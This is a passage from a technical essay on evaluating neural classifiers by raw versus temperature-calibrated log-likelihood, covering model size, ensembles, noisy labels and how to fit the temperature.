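Berta and colleagues ran a second test on 196 tabular data sets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and two kinds of neural network. For each of five random splits of the data, they tried 30 random configurations and used the same criterion to choose both the configuration and the stopping point. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by loss after temperature scaling lowered the test loss in most cases, and the largest decreases were much bigger than the largest increases. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to show a clear advantage. Choosing by raw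 loss stopped training earliest on average, which fits the idea that growing overconfidence hides continued learning.

Ranjan and colleagues found more drastic reversals when the labels were noisy. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, its raw test loss fell, rose and fell again. This double descent disappeared after temperature scaling. In some other cases, temperature scaling produced a double descent that the raw loss had not shown. On satellite images, they compared three schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. One schedule kept the rate constant and another lowered it along a cosine curve, and at epoch 50 temperature scaling reversed which of these two had the lower loss.

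### Objections and replies

Users may receive the untuned probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos argue that a system should be judged by the raw score of the probabilities it delivers. They consider calibration measures useful to developers who can still change the system, but of no practical use when nobody can.

They illustrate this with simulated two-class data. They made two copies of a perfectly calibrated classifier, one overconfident (log-probabilities multiplied by 2) and one underconfident (multiplied by 0.48), and compared them with another calibrated classifier that made more errors on a harder version of the data. All three had the same raw NLL. The overconfident copy had a better Brier score than the classifier on the harder data, so a user who cared about that score would have no reason to reject the copy for being miscalibrated.

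The raw score doesn't reflect that temperatures of 2 and 0.48 would turn the two copies back into the original classifier, which has a lower NLL than the classifier on the harder data. Judging by NLL, a user who can't adjust the probabilities should be indifferent among the three, while a user who can fit a temperature should prefer either copy to the third. The two positions are compatible because calibrated NLL is the raw score of a system that includes a temperature, so they differ only over which system is being evaluated.

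Raw NLL measures the code length that a network achieves as it stands, without temperature scaling. If a sender and a receiver both have the model and the same photographs, the sender can encode each label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that label. The large cat and dog network needs 0.998 bits per label at T = 1, which saves almost nothing over the one bit per label needed without a model.

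But the sender can also put a temperature at the start of the message. At T = 3.14 the labels need only 0.469 bits each. If the temperature takes 32 bits, it saves more than it adds after 61 photographs, and over 10,000 photographs the net saving is more than 5,000 bits. The sender can fit the temperature to the same labels the message encodes, since the 32 bits cover everything needed to transmit the result. Raw NLL is therefore the right code length if the sender and receiver have agreed to use the model unchanged, but if they can design the code, they would include the temperature.

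Fitting a temperature uses extra labelled data, which gives a model an advantage over one that doesn't use any, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same held-out examples. The number needed is usually small. Under standard large-sample theory, fitting one parameter to n examples raises the expected loss on new data by about 1/(2n) nats if the rescaled model is correct. With 1,600 examples this is 0.0003 nats, about a hundredth of the gains on CIFAR-100.

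Many projects already have the labels needed to fit a temperature. Berta and colleagues used one validation set to choose the configuration, stop the training and fit the temperature. They also tried a more careful version with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the temperature on four-fifths of the validation set and measuring the loss on the remaining fifth, but it did no better. When there is no validation set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half and fit the temperature for each half on the other. The objection is stronger when labels are scarce, as the noisy results on small tabular data sets suggest.

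A richer remapping can change the ranking again, as the example of networks A and B showed in the previous section. Calibrated NLL ranked B first, although A's outputs contained more information about the labels. The rule therefore can't guarantee the order that an ideal remapping would give, but it does give the loss a user can reach by fitting one number.

Richer remappings are also more likely to overfit. In their tabular benchmark, Berta and colleagues compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which for two classes can fit any non-decreasing function of the probability. Isotonic regression gave a considerably worse average loss, unlike the well-regularised methods in *CalArena*.

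For two classes, one can check how much the choice of remapping could matter. According to Ferrer and Ramos, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the order-preserving remapping with the lowest loss on the test set itself, and the same remapping is best for every proper scoring rule. This remapping overfits, so its loss is too optimistic an estimate for new data, but it is a valid lower limit for order-preserving remappings on that test set. If one model's calibrated NLL is below the other model's lower limit, no order-preserving remapping of the other model can reverse the ranking on that test set.

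Accuracy might be an adequate substitute for calibrated log-likelihood. It needs no fitted temperature, and the two measures have a correlation of more than 0.95 in the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues. Accuracy is the better measure for a user who only wants the most likely class. However, it does not measure the quality of decisions at thresholds other than 0.5, and a narrow mistake lowers it as much as a confident one.

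In all six early-stopping experiments on images, choosing the epoch by accuracy gave a higher final NLL than choosing it by loss after temperature scaling. On SVHN, it was even worse than choosing by raw NLL. On the tabular data, choosing by accuracy often led to a poor NLL that temperature scaling could not fix. Accuracy is still a useful warning sign. If one model has better accuracy and the other has better raw NLL, temperature is the first thing to check.

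### When to use each figure

The choice depends on what the comparison is for:

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| Which model has the better probabilities exactly as delivered? | Raw NLL |
| How many bits does an unchanged model need to encode the labels? | Raw NLL |
| Which model will have the better probabilities after its user fits a temperature? | Calibrated NLL |
| Did a change in model size, data or training make the outputs more informative, apart from the scale of the logits? | Calibrated NLL |
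| How much does a model lose by having the wrong temperature? | Raw NLL minus calibrated NLL |

Some methods should be judged on both raw and calibrated NLL. Supporters often recommend Bayesian neural networks because their probabilities are supposed to be trustworthy without further adjustment. Raw NLL is a fair test of that claim, and a method that does well on it is useful to someone who has no labels for fitting a temperature. Calibrated NLL tests whether the method also extracts more information from the images. On CIFAR-10, variational inference, K-FAC Laplace and dropout showed little or no such gain for most architectures.

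The models always have to receive the same treatment, because comparing one model's calibrated NLL with another's raw NLL gives the first an advantage unrelated to its design. Publishing the raw NLL, the calibrated NLL and the fitted temperature lets readers choose the figure that suits their use.

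## How optimal temperature and loss change with network size

Temperature distorts a comparison between a small and a large network when size affects their confidence. The way networks learn is a reason to expect that size has this effect.

### Why larger networks can become overconfident

Suppose that a two-class network classifies every training photograph correctly, with a gap of 3 between the logit of the right class and that of the wrong one. On new photographs it is right 90% of the time. The gap is again 3, but in the other 10% of cases it favours the wrong class. If training continues by simply scaling up the logits, the losses change as follows:

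| Logits multiplied by | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.900 | 10% |

A correct prediction with gap g has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−g)), which shrinks towards zero as g grows. A wrong prediction has a loss of ln(1 + e^g), which is close to g. The training set contains no wrong predictions, so a larger gap always lowers the training loss. The best gap for the new photographs is only ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

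A small network that can't fit all its training examples is different, because its remaining mistakes make excess confidence costly during training. If such a network has the same confidence on every input, minimising the training NLL makes that confidence equal to its training accuracy. Its optimal temperature on new data is then

T = ln[a_train / (1 − a_train)] / ln[a_test / (1 − a_test)]

where a_train and a_test are its accuracies on the two sets. A network that is right on 80% of both has an optimal temperature of 1. With 95% on the training set and 85% on new data the temperature is 1.70, and with 99.9% and 90% it is 3.14, as for the large cat and dog network. At a training accuracy of 100% the formula has no finite value, and the logits keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights holds them back.

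In this simplified picture, size raises the optimal temperature because a larger network fits its training set better than it predicts new data. More training data or stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training examples, would weaken the effect. Guo and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation in 2017. They argued that a network with greater capacity can reach a lower training NLL, and that once it classifies nearly all training examples correctly, further reductions come from raising its confidence.

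They also tracked a 110-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-100. When the learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 250, test error and test NLL both fell immediately. NLL then rose over the rest of training, while error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The temperature they fitted to the network rose throughout training.

### The depth and width experiments of 2017

To study the effect of size, Guo and colleagues trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-100. The first varied the number of layers, with 64 convolutional filters in each, and the second varied the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer network. Adding layers or filters could reduce classification error, but it substantially increased ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

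Their results for fully trained networks on CIFAR-100 show how much this affects the loss. The oldest design, LeNet, has five layers. Stochastic depth regularises a network by skipping random layers during training.

| Network | Test error | ECE | Raw NLL | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 0.049 | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.00% | 0.150 | 1.343 | 1.057 |
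| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 0.165 | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.45% | 0.104 | 1.013 | 0.903 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 0.127 | 1.116 | 0.861 |

Temperature scaling lowered LeNet's NLL by 0.008 nats and the ordinary 110-layer ResNet's by 0.454 nats. The ResNet's NLL was 0.166 nats lower than LeNet's at T = 1 and 0.612 nats lower with fitted temperatures. Almost three-quarters of the ResNet's advantage therefore appeared only after temperature scaling.

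Raw NLL also put two pairs of networks in the wrong order. The DenseNet had a lower raw NLL than the ResNet with stochastic depth, and the Wide ResNet had a lower one than the ordinary ResNet, but temperature scaling reversed both orders. On CIFAR-10, it also reversed the order of the DenseNet and the ResNet with stochastic depth (0.223 against 0.296 before, 0.175 against 0.172 after). On both data sets, calibrated NLL ranked the five networks in the same order as accuracy, but raw NLL did not.

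These five networks differ in design as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two 110-layer ResNets had ECEs of 0.165 and 0.127, so regularisation changed confidence without a change in depth. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of a 110-layer ResNet, and its calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They wrote that they could not claim that capacity causes miscalibration, only that the two are closely related. A fair test of size requires choosing the regularisation separately for each network.

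### Newer and much larger image models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trend had continued in 180 image classifiers from 16 families, most of which were pretrained on very large image collections before their final training on ImageNet. The families included the Vision Transformer (ViT), with 87 to 633 million parameters, and BiT, a series of ResNets with 26 to 937 million parameters. For each model, they fitted a temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000.

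ViT, BiT and MLP-Mixer models were accurate and well calibrated compared with older networks, even at T = 1. Within most families, the larger models still had a higher ECE after temperature scaling, but the differences were small. Among BiT models pretrained on ImageNet alone, ECE was 0.0185 for a model with 26 million parameters and 0.0272 for one with 388 million. In the ViT family, moving from a small to a large model raised ECE from 0.010 to 0.017 and cut the error rate from 19.4% to 11.8%. ECE had risen by 0.116 from LeNet to the 110-layer ResNet, although the two papers computed ECE with different kinds of bins.

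In contrast, ResNeXt-WSL models, which learned from hashtags on billions of social media images, became both more accurate and better calibrated as their size increased from 88 to 829 million parameters. Minderer and colleagues left the reason for future work.

The small rise in ECE within the other families is weak evidence of a real trend. Among the BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with the error rate, but whether the slope was positive or negative depended on the number of bins, because the ECE estimate has a bias that depends on a model's accuracy. NLL needs no bins, and it correlated strongly with the error rate across the models. The trend with size also reversed on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. In most families, the larger models stayed better calibrated as the corruption became more severe, especially after temperature scaling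 on clean images.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) extended the comparison to a ViT about 35 times larger than the largest one Minderer and colleagues had tested. This model had a better combination of accuracy and ECE than the earlier models, both with and without temperature scaling. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that calibration must get worse with size.

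Most models in the 2021 comparison were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, but the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was strongly underconfident, with optimal temperatures below 1. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over all classes. To test whether smoothing caused the underconfidence, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 models with different amounts of it. More smoothing lowered the models' confidence. After temperature scaling, the models without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of image corruption, so smoothing had mostly shifted the optimal temperature.

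Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT. This made ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two, because most of its calibration error came from underconfidence.

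That study compared generations of models that differ in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it shows that a more accurate model can need a temperature below 1. Someone comparing image models of different sizes therefore can't assume the larger one is overconfident, and has to fit a temperature to each model to check.

### Optimal temperature across an 8,000-fold range of sizes

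The most direct evidence about size comes from Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*. They varied only the width of two convolutional architectures, VGG16 and WideResNet. Their VGG networks had w, 2w, 4w and 8w filters in successive groups of layers, with w from 2 to 181. The standard version has w = 64 and 15.3 million parameters. Their WideResNet widths ranged from 5 to 453, and the standard version has a width of 160 and 36.8 million parameters. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so both series ran from about a thousandth of the standard size to about eight times it.

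To account for regularisation, Lobacheva and colleagues tuned each width separately. They set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to compare two learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. For VGG, they also compared three rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then retrained each network on all 50,000 images with the best settings. For each width, they trained at least 64 VGG networks or 12 WideResNets and averaged the results to reduce the noise from random starting weights.

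They estimated calibrated NLL by splitting the test set in half and fitting the temperature for each half on the other, as Ashukha and colleagues had done. They averaged the results over five random splits.

The optimal temperature rose with network size, both for single networks and for large ensembles. The result for ensembles is more surprising because averaging many networks already reduces overconfidence. When networks disagree about an image, their average prediction is less extreme than most of the individual ones.

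A short calculation shows why this remedy is incomplete. Take one test image, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance, over repeated training runs, of the probability that a network gives to the true class. An ensemble of n networks uses the average of n such probabilities. This average has mean μ and variance σ²/n. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

expected NLL of the ensemble ≈ −ln μ + σ² / (2μ²n)

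The second term is the loss from random differences between networks, and it shrinks toward zero as n grows. With μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 it is 0.125/n, or 0.0125 nats for ten networks. The first term does not depend on n. If every network gives the true class a probability of about 0.01 because all of them are confident in the same wrong answer, so does their average. Only a higher temperature or better networks can reduce that loss.

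Lobacheva and colleagues used this result to estimate the loss of an infinitely large ensemble at each temperature. They fitted c + b·nᵃ to the measured losses, where c is the limit for large n. The formula predicts a = −1 for large ensembles, but the fitted exponents were slightly closer to zero. The best temperature for the infinite ensemble is the one with the lowest c, and it was higher for larger networks.

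The best temperature can be above or below 1, depending on the architecture and the data set, so as it rises with network size, the default of T = 1 can become a better or worse choice. For example, if the best temperature is 0.8 for a small network and 1 for a larger one, the larger network is better calibrated as trained. Either way, comparing networks at T = 1 favors some sizes over others.

### Double descent in raw NLL and a power law in calibrated NLL

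For single VGG networks on CIFAR-100, raw NLL fell as size increased, then rose, then fell again. The same double descent appeared on CIFAR-10. Calibrated NLL fell steadily with size, and accuracy also improved steadily.

Raw NLL equals calibrated NLL plus the loss from using T = 1 instead of the optimal temperature. Since the first part never rose, the whole of the bump must lie in the second. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

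| Relative size | Calibrated NLL | Extra loss at T = 1 | Raw NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Between sizes 4 and 16, the extra loss grows faster than the calibrated loss falls. A researcher who trained only these two networks and compared their raw NLLs would conclude that the larger one was worse. If they had trained only sizes 1 and 4, or 16 and 64, they would conclude that the larger one was better. For this reason, Lobacheva and colleagues endorsed the rule of comparing networks of different sizes only at their optimal temperatures.

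The calibrated losses in the invented table follow the kind of curve that Lobacheva and colleagues fitted to their data:

calibrated NLL = c + b·sᵃ

The variable s is the number of parameters, and c is the loss that the curve approaches as the network grows. The number b sets how far above c the curve starts, and the negative exponent a sets how quickly it approaches c. In the table, c = 0.9, b = 0.8 and a = −0.5. The fitted value of a was close to −0.5 for both architectures on both data sets. With this exponent, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the gap between the loss and c. Doubling the width has roughly the same effect, because the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width.

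Lobacheva and colleagues found a, b and c by minimising the average squared difference between log₂(y − c) and log₂(b·sᵃ), where y is the measured loss. If c is right, the points (log₂ s, log₂(y − c)) lie close to a straight line with slope a. For any trial value of c, ordinary linear regression gives a and b. Taking logarithms gives the small differences among large networks as much weight as the large differences among small networks, which would otherwise dominate the fit.

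The fit was close over the whole range of sizes, and the exponent matched one that earlier work had derived for the test error of simpler networks. But a curve with three free parameters can fit many smoothly falling sequences. The value of c is also extrapolated, and a small change in it alters the fitted exponent. The measurements are therefore better evidence for a smooth decline in calibrated NLL than for an exponent of exactly −0.5.

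These results also cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and two convolutional architectures. The ImageNet comparisons described above include only a few sizes per family and focus on ECE, so they don't test the power law. Studies of language models have also found that loss follows a power law in model size, but they didn't fit a temperature to each model.

### Ensembles of networks of different sizes

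Calibrated NLL doesn't always improve with size. For ensembles of several VGG networks on CIFAR-100, it fell as the member networks grew, then rose once they passed a certain size. For WideResNet, the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble also rose at the largest sizes. Temperature can't explain these increases, because every ensemble already had its optimal temperature.

The likely reason is that large networks gain less from averaging. Lobacheva and colleagues suggested that wide networks may make more similar predictions, which leaves less random variation to average out, or that the largest networks may have needed more careful regularisation than the grid of settings allowed. The rise was much stronger when they switched off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which supports the second explanation, but they considered the question open.

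With a fixed total number of parameters, one can train either a single wide network or several narrower ones and average their predictions. Lobacheva and colleagues call the second option a memory split. For every total they show, including some below the standard size of one network, a memory split gave the lowest calibrated NLL.

If the power law for network size has an exponent of −0.5, dividing the parameters among n networks puts each one's loss √n times as far from c. In the invented table, one network of size 64 has a calibrated NLL of 1.00, while each of four networks of size 16 has 1.10, so the split is better only if averaging the four lowers the NLL by more than 0.10. If an infinite ensemble of the smaller networks would gain G nats over a single one, and the gap to that infinite ensemble shrinks as 1/n, four networks gain 0.75 G. This exceeds 0.10 when G is above 0.133.

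Each single network and each ensemble had a fitted temperature, so the reduction in overconfidence from averaging does not fully explain why an ensemble of smaller networks outperformed one large network of the same total size. The ensemble was also more accurate across a wide range of total sizes, although the best number of networks was sometimes smaller for accuracy than for calibrated NLL.

Using four networks instead of one took moderately more computing time. At a total of four times the standard VGG size, one epoch of training took 42 seconds for the single network and 64 seconds for four networks trained one after another. Prediction took 111 seconds for the single network and 132 seconds for the four. The four networks could also run in parallel on separate machines.

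Lobacheva and colleagues then checked whether the laws could predict the best split without training every ensemble. They trained six networks of each size, measured the calibrated NLL of ensembles of one to four networks, and extrapolated to larger ensembles. In most cases the predicted split was the best one or next to it. The errors in the predicted losses were 1% to 10% of the losses. This is a stronger test than a close fit, because it checks the law for ensemble size against losses that weren't used to fit it.

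### Noisy labels and the best width

The classic experiments on double descent found it in accuracy, using noisy labels, no regularisation and very long training. Temperature scaling can't remove double descent in accuracy, so Lobacheva and colleagues suspected that calibrated NLL might also show it under those conditions.

Ranjan and colleagues trained networks under similar conditions, using versions of ResNet-18 with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters in successive groups of layers, where k ranged from 2 to the standard 64. They used the set of human labels for CIFAR-10 in which about 40% are wrong, and trained networks of every width to convergence without early stopping. The validation and test labels were equally noisy, so even a perfect classifier would have had a high test loss.

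The experiments compared single networks with networks transformed after training. The transforms were temperature scaling, ensembling over eight training runs, and stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights from the end of each epoch of one run and uses the result as a single network.

Single networks did best at a width of about 10. When Ranjan and colleagues combined weight averaging with ensembling, the best width was about 50 for the error rate and about 25 for the loss after temperature scaling. The error rate fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the double descent became weaker. Choosing the width based on single networks would have made the networks in the final system several times too narrow.

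Temperature scaling doesn't change which class is predicted, so it can't have caused the best width for error rate to shift from 10 to 50. That shift came from averaging networks. The best width for loss also shifted when networks were averaged, though by less, and the loss already included a fitted temperature. The width experiment is therefore evidence that the best size depends on what is done after training, but not that temperature alone changes it.

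The shift seems to come from how networks memorise wrong labels. Ranjan and colleagues tracked predictions on the training images across epochs and found that the predicted class changed about twice as often for mislabelled images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging over epochs therefore cancels much of what the network learned from the wrong labels and keeps most of what it learned from the correct ones. In the part of training where the reversal occurred, weight averaging lowered the training error on correctly labelled images and raised it on mislabelled ones. A wide network has more capacity to learn from both correct and wrong labels, so it gains more from a procedure that mainly removes what it learned from the wrong ones.

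Longer training has a similar effect to greater width, since both increase a network's ability to memorise. The results over epochs are more extensive and show how the effect depends on noise. In the next table, the first row for each data set gives the epoch with the best loss for single networks, and the second gives the epoch with the best loss after all three transforms. The epochs were chosen on validation data, and the losses are on test data. The satellite images have fairly accurate labels, but a picture from above often doesn't show enough to identify how people use the land.

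| Data | Epoch chosen by | Epoch | Raw NLL of single networks | NLL after all transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | Single networks | 90 | 0.435 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | Transformed networks | 100 | 0.433 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | Single networks | 8 | 1.511 | 1.437 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | Transformed networks | 25 | 1.643 | 1.399 |
| Satellite images | Single networks | 2 | 1.583 | 1.494 |
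| Satellite images | Transformed networks | 50 | 2.831 | 1.305 |

The choice hardly mattered with correct labels. The raw loss of single networks on the satellite images rose by almost 80% between epochs 2 and 50, but the later networks produced a better final system. Averaging accounts for part of this gain, because choosing by the error rate after the transforms instead of before lowered the final error from 37.95% to 34.93%. Temperature accounts for much of the difference between the raw and final losses, because Ranjan and colleagues found that the single networks' loss on these images was far lower once each had a fitted temperature.

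### When temperature scaling creates a double descent

The double descents that Ranjan and colleagues found only after temperature scaling appeared over training epochs, not network widths. Growing overconfidence can hide a second descent in the raw NLL. Suppose that, after its first minimum, a network's calibrated NLL goes from 1.50 to 1.62 and back to 1.56, because it first memorises wrong labels and later learns something useful. If the extra loss at T = 1 grows from 0.02 to 0.20 to 0.70 over the same period, the raw NLL goes from 1.52 to 1.82 to 2.26. The raw NLL rises throughout, and the second descent appears only when temperature scaling removes the extra loss.

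Ranjan and colleagues report that temperature scaling generally made the loss and error curves follow the same pattern, which fits this explanation. The presence or absence of a bump in the loss curve therefore doesn't prove whether the temperature is right. In the VGG experiments, temperature caused the bump, since calibrated NLL and accuracy both improved steadily with size. Where accuracy itself gets worse and then better, calibrated NLL should usually do the same.

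According to Ranjan and colleagues, the transforms rarely change which network is best when the labels are clean, the regularisation is strong, or the data are too plentiful for the network to overfit. In these cases the untransformed networks tend to improve steadily with size or training time. The VGG results suggest that the first two conditions aren't reliable. CIFAR-100 has mostly correct labels, and Lobacheva and colleagues tuned the regularisation for each width, but some larger networks still had worse raw NLL than smaller, less accurate ones.

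## Fitting the temperature on held-out data

Comparing networks of different sizes at their optimal temperatures requires an estimate of the temperature for each network. The standard procedure comes from Guo and colleagues and has four steps:

1. Finish training the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run the network on labelled examples that played no part in fitting the weights, and save the logits and true labels.
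3. Find the T that gives the lowest average NLL on these examples.
4. Divide the logits of a different set of examples by this T and report their average NLL.

Step 4 gives an estimate of the calibrated NLL. Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for two-class models. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and a constant to a model's outputs, while temperature scaling fits only the multiplier and uses the same one for every class.

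Saved probabilities can replace the logits in step 2, but if a log rounds a confidence of 0.99999 to 1, every other class has a probability of zero, and a wrong prediction has an infinite loss. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) therefore recommends saving the logits. It also notes that a temperature fitted to already scaled outputs multiplies the temperature applied earlier. In one of its cases, the software had already applied T = 0.50, and the fit to the software's outputs implied a total temperature of 2.10.

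### The original results

Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling on 19 combinations of data set and network, covering photographs and text, each with 872 to 25,000 held-out examples. It lowered the test NLL in all 19 and ECE in 18. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles on which the network's ECE was already below 0.01.

They also tried matrix scaling and a simpler method, vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and constant for each class. The table gives the test NLL for some of the networks:

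| Data and network | Held-out examples | Raw | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 5,000 | 0.329 | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 5,000 | 1.498 | 1.044 | 1.049 | 2.564 |
| Birds (200 species), 50-layer ResNet | 2,897 | 0.979 | 0.879 | 0.902 | 2.334 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 25,000 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.874 | did not converge |
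| 20 News (articles in 20 categories), 3-layer network | 2,259 | 0.795 | 0.739 | 0.730 | 0.909 |

Vector scaling fitted nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it came close to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling did slightly better on CIFAR-10, where it has 110 parameters. On CIFAR-100 it has 10,100 parameters, twice the number of held-out images, and it overfitted badly. The regularised methods in *CalArena* later avoided much of this problem. In 2017, though, temperature scaling did about as well with its single parameter as any other method Guo and colleagues tested on images.

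### The condition for the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. The NLL of one example with logits z₁, …, z_K and true class y is

ℓ(β) = ln[exp(βz₁) + … + exp(βz_K)] − βz_y

and its slope is

ℓ′(β) = Σ_k p_k(β) z_k − z_y

The sum on the right is the expected logit, the average of the logits weighted by the scaled probabilities. At the best temperature, the slope averaged over all examples is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit.

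Of the ten photographs with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, five show cats, three show dogs and two show foxes. The average true-class logit is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3. At T = 1 the expected logit is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575, which is too high, so the model is overconfident. The expected logit equals the average true-class logit at T = 2.15.

Guo and colleagues derived the same condition by maximising entropy. Of all the probability assignments whose expected logit matches the average true-class logit, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy. The condition also implies that, at the best temperature, the NLL on the fitting data equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions, which is a quick way to check whether a solver has worked.

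The second derivative of ℓ is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in β. *VOLTA* (2026) gives a short proof that the loss is strictly convex, and so has at most one minimum, unless all the logits are equal.

The loss is not convex in T, because it levels off after it starts to rise, which a convex function cannot do. As T grows, the probabilities approach 1/K and the loss approaches ln K from below. For the large cat and dog network, which is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.999, the NLL is 0.475 at T = 10, 0.570 at T = 20 and 0.608 at T = 30. The loss still has only one minimum, because each T corresponds to exactly one β. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes the loss as convex in ln T, which the same argument rules out. Its ternary search, which repeatedly discards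 a third of the interval, still works because it needs only a single minimum.

Sometimes no finite β is best. If the model ranks the true class first on every held-out example, a larger β always lowers the loss, and T goes to zero. Mattei and Loureiro note that this usually means the held-out set is too small, in which case the fit increases overconfidence. They suggest requiring β ≤ 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. This is safe for an overconfident model, but it prevents scaling from correcting underconfident ones such as ConvNeXt. Berta and colleagues instead mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform forecast of weight 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out examples. This keeps every probability above zero and allows T to fall below 1.

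### Choosing a solver

Newton's method uses both derivatives, repeatedly replacing β by β − L′(β)/L″(β), where L is the average loss. It converges very fast close to the minimum, but the starting point matters. At β = 1, the large cat and dog network is so confident that its loss has almost no curvature. The slope is 0.684 and the second derivative is 0.048, so the first step goes to β = −13.3, far from the best value of 0.318. Starting from β = 0, the same method reaches 0.318 in four steps. A practical version therefore has to limit the step size or start from a carefully chosen β.

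L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimization method that estimates curvature from successive slopes instead of computing it directly. Guo and colleagues used it in their published code. Berta and colleagues found that most existing implementations apply it to T, even though the loss isn't convex in T, and that the choice of step size sometimes left the result short of the minimum.

Berta and colleagues proposed bisection instead. Because the loss is convex in β, its slope increases with β, and the minimum is where the slope crosses zero. They start with ln β between −16 and 16, check the sign of the slope at the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the crossing. After 30 rounds, the remaining interval is about 0.00000003 wide. Bisection needs no step size, and working with ln β keeps the temperature positive.

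They compared this solver with the code of Guo and colleagues and with three software packages, using XGBoost models on their benchmark of tabular data. Bisection was faster than all of them and gave an equal or lower test loss. On the Brier score, where temperature scaling helped less, only the good implementations did better than leaving the probabilities unscaled. A paper that reports no benefit from temperature scaling may therefore have used a faulty solver.

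Speed matters mainly to someone who fits a temperature after every epoch. For a single fit, Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of conjugate gradients, another standard method, which took a fraction of a second. The Python library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling with Brent's method, another one-dimensional search. A grid of candidate temperatures is also usually adequate. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* uses steps of about 8%, which it describes as finer than the sampling noise. The chosen temperature is then at most about 4% from the best one, which would raise the large cat and dog network's loss by about 0.0003 nats.

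### Why the training set gives the wrong temperature

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by β multiplies the logits by β. Training already adjusts these parameters to minimise the training NLL, so once an unregularised network has converged, its training loss has zero slope at β = 1. Fitting a temperature to the training set then returns T = 1, no matter how overconfident the network is on new data.

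Weight decay makes a temperature fitted on the training set worse. It keeps the logits smaller than minimizing the training NLL alone would, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises the network's confidence. If the network classifies every training example correctly, the fitted temperature goes to zero.

The held-out set can already have served other purposes, as long as the network's weights were not fitted to its labels. Guo and colleagues allow the temperature to be fitted on the same set used to choose training settings. Berta and colleagues used one set both to fit the temperature and to decide when to stop training, and found no benefit from a stricter separation.

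### Why the objective should be NLL

Minimising ECE in step 3 instead would generally not give the temperature needed to compare NLLs. Suppose a two-class model has confidence 0.80 on 80% of its inputs and 0.99 on the rest, and is right 80% of the time on both groups.

| Temperature | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest ECE) | 0.038 | 0.586 |
| 1.74 (lowest NLL) | 0.115 | 0.545 |

ECE weights each input equally, and raising T harms the calibration of the larger group faster than it improves that of the smaller one, so ECE is lowest at T = 1. NLL is lowest at T = 1.74 because the model's mistakes at confidence 0.99 have a loss of 4.6 nats each, and reducing those losses lowers NLL more than perfect calibration on the other inputs would. Someone who needs an accurate average confidence might therefore prefer T = 1, but a comparison of this model's NLL with another's has to use T = 1.74, or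 it will include 0.041 nats that a better temperature would remove.

ECE is also awkward to minimise because a small change in T can move predictions from one bin to another. The measured value then jumps, so a solver has no reliable slope to follow.

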